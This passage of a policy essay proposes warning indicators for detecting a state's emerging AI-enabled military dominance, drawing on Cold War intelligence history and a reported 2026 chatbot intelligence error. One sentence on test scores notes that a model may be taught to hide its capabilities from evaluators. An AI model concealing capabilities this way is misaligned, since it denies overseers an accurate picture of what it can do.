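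According to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of White House advisers, the KGB also ran a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100. The KGB considered a Soviet score of 60 safe and 40 dangerously low. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. The model combined some 40,000 pieces of information, but it could not show whether the United States intended to attack. A government that tracked its position in AI with a single number could alarm itself in the same way.

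The programme ran at a time when the Soviet Union had real reasons to worry. The United States was expanding its forces, holding naval exercises close to Soviet waters and preparing to put missiles in West Germany that could hit the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. During the NATO exercise Able Archer-83 in November 1983, KGB headquarters wrongly told its offices that American bases had gone on alert. Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war, and some doubt that Soviet leaders ever expected an attack.

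Grabo warns that analysts can mistake a rival's defensive move for an offensive one if they don't know what their own side has just done. This nearly happened during Able Archer-83. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of American air forces in Europe, saw signs of a Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness. The advisory board later judged that his decision turned out well, although he did not know how seriously Moscow was taking the exercise.

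Another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had reasoned more carefully than RYaN's managers, noticing that most of the signs he would expect of an attack were missing. He was on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

### The Chinese ship of 2026

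AI helped to produce a more recent false alarm. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September 2026), Lillis and Cohen reported that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report had claimed that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials. Aircraft were reportedly in the air and armed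 personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely and found the mistake. One source said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product.

There is less evidence than the number of articles suggests. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the story to CNN and its four anonymous sources. Three senators have asked for official investigations, but their letter relies on public reports and does not independently establish what happened, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Counting these accounts as separate confirmations would be the error Grabo describes.

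Details have also changed in the retelling. Al Bayan, summarising the National Interest analysis, dates the incident to 26 September, eight days after CNN published the story. It also says the chatbot misidentified the ship, whereas CNN reported that it got the cargo wrong.

If CNN's account is right, the analyst's second use of AI added no evidence but made a guess look like finished intelligence. Such mistakes are especially likely when the danger is rare. Suppose one cargo in 10,000 contains nuclear parts and a chatbot wrongly flags one harmless cargo in 100. Even if it never missed a real case, about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. Someone would have to check each alarm against the original documents, but officials told CNN that the government has no single standard for verifying what these systems produce.

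### Why AI is harder to watch than missiles

Satellites ended the missile gap by photographing launch pads, which are hard to mistake for anything else, but a photograph can't show how capable an AI model is. Private companies built more than 90 per cent of the leading models in 2025, according to the analysis that Al Bayan summarises. A government therefore has to watch several firms in its rival's country, and may not fully understand the firms in its own. The strongest models may also be unreleased, and a government could keep a military model secret permanently.

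Most AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that this makes a state's purposes hard to read at every stage, from the data and chips that go into a model to the way people use it. Chips bought for climate research can run military simulations, and a model that answers customers' questions can be adapted to analyse intelligence. The easier it is to convert a civilian system, the less warning a rival gets. Grabo's argument that a massive build-up reveals intention is weaker for AI, because a country has good commercial reasons to build as many data centres as it can afford.

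Test scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. A score may be too high because the developer trained the model on similar questions, or because the test leaves out real difficulties, such as human defenders, who are missing from AISI's simulated networks. It may be too low because the testers gave the model too little time or the developer taught it to hide what it can do.

Software is also easy to copy. A spy who steals an AI model leaves the original in place, so there is no equivalent of the empty site left behind when an army moves a missile. A correct assessment of a rival's AI could be out of date within a day of such a theft. Hickey suggests that AI could help analysts pick out military activity from large amounts of data, but could also flood them with false information. He does not predict which effect will be larger.

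Hickey thinks computing power is the most promising thing to monitor, because running millions of copies of a model takes chips, buildings and electricity that are hard to hide. But counting chips gives only an upper limit on what a rival could do with them. The analysts of 1958 had a similar limit for Soviet missile factories, and it was more than a hundred times the number of missiles the Soviet Union chose to deploy.

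## Which indicators would show dominance emerging

A state could lead the world in AI and still be unable to overpower anyone, so analysts need indicators for each step of the argument. These fall into five groups: a widening lead, the leader's conversion of that lead into usable force, erosion of rivals' nuclear deterrents, alarm among rivals, and strain on the alliances and treaties that support the international order.

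Some indicators come from published work. Epoch AI tracks the gap between leading models, Pruet and colleagues propose ways to measure usable computing power, and Miles Brundage discusses unexplained computing power in his 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threatened states to sabotage AI projects. The remaining indicators, and all the thresholds, are inferences from the argument.

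The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies the same warning method to the danger of AI systems escaping human control. It distinguishes indicators (signs that might reveal the danger) from indications (documented cases of those signs). For dominance, there are many more indicators than indications.

### Government control and secrecy at the laboratories

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched Western journals for reactions to a discovery he had published about nuclear fission. He found almost nothing on fission, which had recently been one of the busiest subjects in physics. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a bomb.

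A sudden silence from AI researchers could be a similar clue. But AI companies already withhold a great deal for commercial reasons, so analysts would first have to establish how much each laboratory normally publishes and how often it releases models. Analysts would also have no silence to notice if nobody had been publishing on the subject. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, a way to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The British intelligence agency GCHQ discovered it and kept it secret for years before anyone described it openly.

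The American government has shown how quickly it can restrict a company's best models. Aydoğan Ağlarcı reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026) that on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It had released Fable 5 three days earlier, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

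The loss of access to Fable 5 probably had an ordinary explanation. Anthropic said officials believed that someone had found a way around its safeguards. The company called the flaws minor and said it was working to restore access. From Beijing, though, the episode could have looked like a government taking control of a new weapon.

In October, Donald Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). A rival might find the task force alarming too, but its known work is oversight. It has 120 days to make recommendations and is considering whether companies should have to report incidents (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, wants the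 government to be able to check companies' safety claims itself, though he also cautions against a broad slowdown (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

Evidence of state control would be much stronger if the government decided who could work on a model, moved researchers to secret sites, or reserved a laboratory's chips for military work.

### Military budgets and contracts

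The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group received $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026. For 2027, the Pentagon asked for $53.6 billion, more than 230 times as much. A foreign analyst who saw only those two figures might conclude that the United States was preparing for a war fought with autonomous weapons.

Most of the increase has a less dramatic explanation. Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight* quotes an official who said the request brings together all the department's unmanned programmes. The group would also have up to five years to spend the money, though it could do so in two if necessary. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives the breakdown:

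| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Autonomy that lets systems work together | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Less than a third of the money would buy unmanned systems. If all of that went on drones costing $35,000 each, like Iran's Shahed, it would buy about 480,000, or fewer than 100,000 a year over five years. China could probably make more than eight million drones a year, although most would be smaller and cheaper.

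The request was also not yet law in August, when *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reported that three of the four congressional committees had marked it up. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted about $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. It is unclear how much of this overlaps with the $53.6 billion. If reconciliation failed, the Pentagon might buy fewer traditional weapons to pay for drones, according to *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026).

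Deliveries are therefore a better indicator than budgets. Hegseth expects the Pentagon to handle hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years. If the Pentagon receives them, it will have improved greatly on the Replicator programme. Even then, the drones may not fight well together. Fox News' *Pentagon jumps from $225M to $55B on drones* notes that fully autonomous coordination at scale is still a technical challenge, especially when an enemy disrupts communications.

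Changes in organisation are also indicators. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new headquarters is an early sign of conversion. A later and more convincing sign would be its units repeatedly beating larger conventional forces in exercises.

Contracts show which models an army has come to rely on. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes French agreements with the AI company Mistral to supply models and software to the armed forces, as part of a plan to invest €2 billion in defence AI by 2030. It also reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but nobody has confirmed what Claude did.

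All these signs are easier to see in democracies, where governments have to ask legislatures for money. Chinese engineers have experimented with drone swarms and armed "robot wolves", but outsiders cannot judge with high confidence how mature China's systems are, according to a Brookings Institution report cited by Grantland and colleagues. The indicators would therefore probably reveal American dominance sooner than Chinese dominance.

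### Checking what computing power is used for

Like Hickey, Brundage thinks computing power is the most promising thing to monitor. Governments can estimate roughly how much a rival has, but they find it much harder to learn who is using it and for what.

To track chips, manufacturers could first record where each one went, so that inspectors could check it was still there. Smuggling would leave gaps in these records. The people using the chips may also be in a different country from them. Brundage cites a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese companies that flew suitcases of hard drives abroad to use data centres there. Tracking will become harder as China makes more of its own chips. Current efforts would bring 70 per cent of the chip supply chain into China by 2028, according to a forecast in Grantland and colleagues.

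Electricity use can indicate how much computing a data centre is doing. If a site that usually draws 100 megawatts begins to draw 300, its owner has probably added chips or started a very large job. But observers can't tell from power use whether a site is running a weather forecast or a weapons simulation, and a government could spread secret work across many ordinary data centres. Brundage doubts that any single signal visible from outside will be enough to distinguish civilian from military use.

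Inspectors inside the building could learn more, but they might also learn trade or military secrets. Brundage suggests hardware that would confirm particular facts about a computation without revealing the rest. He would model the inspections on nuclear and chemical weapons inspections, which took years of research and negotiation to establish. Even perfect inspections would miss differences in algorithms, and a country with better algorithms can get more from the same chips.

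Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, think military and civilian AI are too closely integrated for traditional arms control. They propose that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. This would make innocent activity easier to identify, as long as nobody hid military work in a civilian system.

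Brundage uses the term "dark compute" for computing power whose use nobody has accounted for. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors can estimate dark compute by subtracting the known work from the most that all the chips could have done. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors confirm how 95 per cent of them spent the year. If training a leading model takes 100,000 chips three months, the other 50,000 could have trained two. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for more than 97.5 per cent of the chips. In a larger industry they would have to account for an even higher share. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States has over five million AI chips, so 50,000 would be less than 1 per cent of the total.

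The number of chips in a country is also a poor measure of how many its government could use in an emergency. Pruet and colleagues therefore propose two measures. National Inference Compute is the rate at which a country can keep producing AI output of a given quality. Compute Mobilization Latency is how long a country's computing power takes to become available after its government decides to use it for a national purpose. A country with fewer chips could have the advantage in a short crisis if its government could redirect them in a week while its rival took six months.

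### The indicators and their readings

The table lists 18 indicators. The last column gives each indicator's reading in late 2026, using figures from earlier sections where they exist. "Unknown" means the public evidence is insufficient to give a reading, because governments or companies keep the relevant facts secret.

| Family | What to measure | Basis | Who can observe it | Innocent explanation | Threshold | Late 2026 |
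|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Months between the leader's best model and its main rival's | Published | Anyone who can test released models | The rival delays a release | Over 14 months, for half a year | Not crossed: about 7 months |
| Lead | Usable compute: how much each government can call on, and how soon | Published | Governments, cloud companies | Commercial demand | Ten times the rival's, within a month | Unknown |
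| Lead | Dark compute: advanced chips with no known use | Published | Inspectors, chipmakers, power companies | Trade secrets, idle chips | Enough to train a leading model in a year | Unknown |
| Lead | Secrecy and state control at laboratories | Inferred | Researchers, customers | Fear of theft or misuse | Two leading laboratories stop publishing and releasing their best models for six months on government orders | Not crossed: one order to one company |
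| Conversion | Time from prototype to mass fielding | Inferred | Legislatures, journalists, satellites | Wartime urgency | Shorter than the lead in models | Not crossed: Replicator fell far short |
| Conversion | Autonomous weapons delivered each year | Inferred | Auditors, intelligence agencies | Replacing losses | Over a million, and twice the rival's output | Not crossed: millions are still a plan |
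| Conversion | Results of exercises with jamming and deception | Inferred | Participants, allies | A weak or scripted opponent | AI-equipped units repeatedly beat forces three times as large | Unknown |
| Conversion | The rival's spies losing access to the leader's networks | Inferred | The rival's intelligence agency | Routine software upgrades | Half of long-held access gone in a month | Unknown |
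| Nuclear | Submarine-tracking sensors at sea | Inferred | Navies, ship trackers | Ocean science, protecting cables | They follow all the rival's missile submarines on patrol for a month | Unknown: no public demonstration |
| Nuclear | Time between satellite images of missile trucks | Inferred | Satellite trackers, armed forces | Mapping, farming | Under 10 minutes, day and night | Unknown |
| Nuclear | Interceptors for long-range missiles | Inferred | Legislatures, launch trackers | Defence against a smaller power | About 2,500 | Not crossed: the United States has 44 |
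| Alarm | Launch on warning | Inferred | Satellites, intelligence agencies | General modernisation | The rival keeps most silo missiles armed and practises launching them on warning | Not crossed: China is pursuing it but probably stores most warheads |
| Alarm | Official statements that AI threatens the deterrent | Inferred | Anyone | Institutes seeking money | The claim appears in a leader's speech or official policy | Not crossed: over 100 Chinese studies, but no official statement among them |
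| Alarm | Sabotage of AI projects | Published | Victims, security companies | Crime or accident | Two destructive attacks in a year that investigators trace to a state | Unknown |
| Alarm | Contact between the rival governments | Inferred | Diplomats, journalists | A trade dispute | The rival suspends talks for three months | Not crossed: new talks planned |
| Strain | Allies seeking their own nuclear weapons | Inferred | Inspectors, intelligence agencies | Civilian nuclear power | An ally without the bomb starts making fuel for one or leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not crossed on known evidence: France is enlarging an existing arsenal |
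| Strain | Allies replacing the leader's AI | Inferred | Companies, journalists | Support for local industry | Three large allies do so in their armed forces | Not crossed: France has begun |
| Strain | The leader trading AI access for unrelated concessions | Inferred | Allied governments | Safety rules | It does so openly with an ally | Not crossed: no such demand reported in June |

The threshold for interceptors is the earlier estimate of how many it would take to stop 31 Chinese warheads accompanied by decoys. The 14-month threshold is the widest gap in Epoch AI's measurements.

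An average score can miss an important lead in one field. Pruet and colleagues use the term "spiky AI" for systems with extraordinary abilities in narrow areas. If the leader's models were seven months ahead overall but three years ahead at designing sensors, the first indicator would not show the three-year lead. Analysts should also measure the gap separately for skills such as cyberattack and engineering.

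Much of the warning time has gone once submarine-detecting sensors are at sea. Large military orders for superconductors that work at higher temperatures might appear years earlier. Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, can be very sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's hull, but they need extreme cold, which makes them less practical at sea. Pruet and colleagues write that AI is beginning to show promise in the search for higher-temperature versions, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Hospitals and power companies would want the material too, so the orders alone would be weak evidence.

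Britain's reaction to the June order is an example of the last group of indicators. am.ee reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the interruption had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. He pointed to a £1.1 billion British investment in AI chips. This is the kind of response to expect from allies that doubt their access to American AI, though it falls well short of replacing that AI in the armed forces.

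### How to combine the families

One simple rule is to count a family as active once at least two of its indicators have crossed their thresholds. This guards against a single misleading sign. What matters next is which families are active together:

| Active families | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| Lead only | The leader could become dominant, but its rival may catch up first |
| Conversion only | An ordinary military build-up |
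| Nuclear only | A dangerous weakness in someone's deterrent, whatever caused it |
| Lead and conversion | Subnuclear dominance may be emerging |
| Lead, conversion and nuclear | A strategic monopoly may be emerging |
| Alarm, without lead or conversion | A scare, which could still cause a war |

A lead in AI produces dominance only if a power converts it into military or cyber capability. Mitre told the Senate that, historically, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. Conversion could mean building millions of drones, but a leader in cyber operations could convert its lead within weeks, and the only sign might be that its rival's spies were losing access.

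Alarm should be assessed separately because a mistaken fear can be as dangerous as a justified one. Strain on the international order mainly measures damage. It shows that allies have lost confidence, but the cause may be a president's speeches rather than AI.

None of the 11 indicators with a public reading had crossed its threshold in late 2026, so no family was active on the public evidence. But seven indicators were unknown, including two in each of the first three families, so any of those families could be active without the public knowing. Public figures for fielding and deliveries make a hidden drone army unlikely, but they are much less useful for ruling out a hidden advantage in cyber operations.

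Governments could fill some of these gaps by pooling their knowledge with the companies'. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an opinion article in the Oman Observer, proposes a weekly meeting of American laboratory leaders and senior intelligence officials to examine incidents and newly discovered capabilities. The companies could describe their unreleased models, which would help a government judge its own side's lead. But they would also have a commercial interest in how officials interpreted a rival's capabilities.

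### Two invented snapshots

In one hypothetical case, country A has secretly pulled far ahead of country B by 2029. On government orders, A's two best laboratories have published nothing for eight months and released only weaker models, so A's publicly visible lead over B is still eight months. A tenth of A's chips have no known use, and A's government can call on ten times as much computing power within days as B's government can. Five months after building the first prototype, A's navy has 20,000 small underwater drones at sea. They have followed all of B's missile submarines for a month, while satellites photograph B's missile trucks every few minutes. In secret exercises, A's AI-equipped units keep beating forces three times their size. B's leaders are calm and A's allies are content, even though B's spies have lost most of their access to A's networks. The spies' managers blame a software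 upgrade.

In the other snapshot, A's president announces A has built a superintelligence. A's models have been 15 months ahead on public tests for half a year, mainly because B's companies have delayed their releases. A has requested a huge drone budget but received few drones, and inspectors can account for nearly all its chips. B nevertheless arms its silo missiles and practises launching them on warning. B's leader says AI threatens B's deterrent, B's agents wreck two of A's data centres, and B suspends talks. A demands trade concessions from its allies for access to its models. Three large allies switch their armed forces to other models, and one of them leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

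| Indicator over its threshold? | Real dominance | Scare |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between models | No | Yes |
| Usable compute | Yes | No |
| Dark compute | Yes | No |
| Secrecy at laboratories | Yes | No |
| Time to mass fielding | Yes | No |
| Weapons delivered | No | No |
| Exercise results | Yes | No |
| Spies losing access | Yes | No |
| Submarine-tracking sensors | Yes | No |
| Satellite images of trucks | Yes | No |
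| Interceptors | No | No |
| Launch on warning | No | Yes |
| Official statements of fear | No | Yes |
| Sabotage | No | Yes |
| Talks suspended | No | Yes |
| Allies seeking the bomb | No | Yes |
| Allies replacing the leader's AI | No | Yes |
| Trading access for concessions | No | Yes |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The two situations have equal totals, so a government that added up its warning signs would think them equally serious. The combination rule distinguishes them because the lead, conversion and nuclear families of indicators are all active in the first, while only the alarm and strain families are active in the second.

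The public would probably worry more about the scare, because nearly all of its signs would be in the newspapers, while most signs of real dominance would be visible only to intelligence agencies or to A itself. Outsiders might notice that A's laboratories had gone quiet and that its navy was launching many underwater drones. Either could have an innocent explanation, but together they would justify a much closer look.

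Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how likely dominance is in each snapshot. Suppose each of the first three families is active in 75 per cent of cases when dominance is emerging and 15 per cent when it isn't. The figures are 60 and 30 per cent for alarm, and 60 and 40 per cent for strain. Starting from a 2 per cent chance of dominance, the first snapshot raises the estimate to 49 per cent and the second lowers it to about 0.2 per cent. The calculation treats the families as independent, which probably makes 49 per cent too high, because a country at war might impose secrecy, field weapons quickly and buy better sensors all at once without becoming dominant.

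In the first snapshot, B needs to protect its submarines and trucks and find out what A's unexplained chips are doing. In the second, B most urgently needs to take its missiles off alert, and A could help by inviting inspectors and withdrawing its president's claim. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) advises governments to prepare for AI crises without waiting for certainty. That is good advice for planning, but a government that also assumed the worst when reading its indicators could escalate a false alarm into a war.

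### What would count against dominance

Some findings would lower the probability of dominance. The clearest would be that a rival repeatedly matched the leader's best models within a few months, including in cyber operations and weapons design. Poor security at the leading laboratories would also count against a lasting lead. Brundage cites a RAND finding that AI companies are years away from reliably stopping skilled state hackers. If that is still true when a company makes a breakthrough, rivals may soon steal it.

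Independent auditors could look for a hidden lead. Kupor suggested outside audits to check companies' safety, but auditors with enough access could also confirm that a laboratory had no unreleased model far better than its public ones. Rivals would need a reason to trust the auditors, particularly if the leader's government had appointed them.

Failure to turn an AI lead into military advantage may be easier to demonstrate than success. For example, the leader's AI-equipped units might lose exercises whenever the opponent jammed their communications, or its military might leave much of its drone budget unspent. Several years of such results would be strong evidence against subnuclear dominance, even if the leader's AI models kept improving.

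B could test its nuclear deterrent by sending its quietest submarine to sea and having its own navy hunt for it with the best sensors and AI available. If the hunters kept losing the submarine, a strategic monopoly would be less likely, though A's sensors might be better than B's. The test would not measure B's vulnerability to cyberattacks or drones.

As in the missile gap, a search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it was thorough. In the million-chip example, inspectors who could account for 99 per cent of the chips would have nearly ruled out a secret leading model trained at home that year. A low score on public tests is much weaker evidence, because the leader can keep its best models private. A rival's calm is also weak evidence, because the rival may have misread the signs, as B did in the first snapshot.
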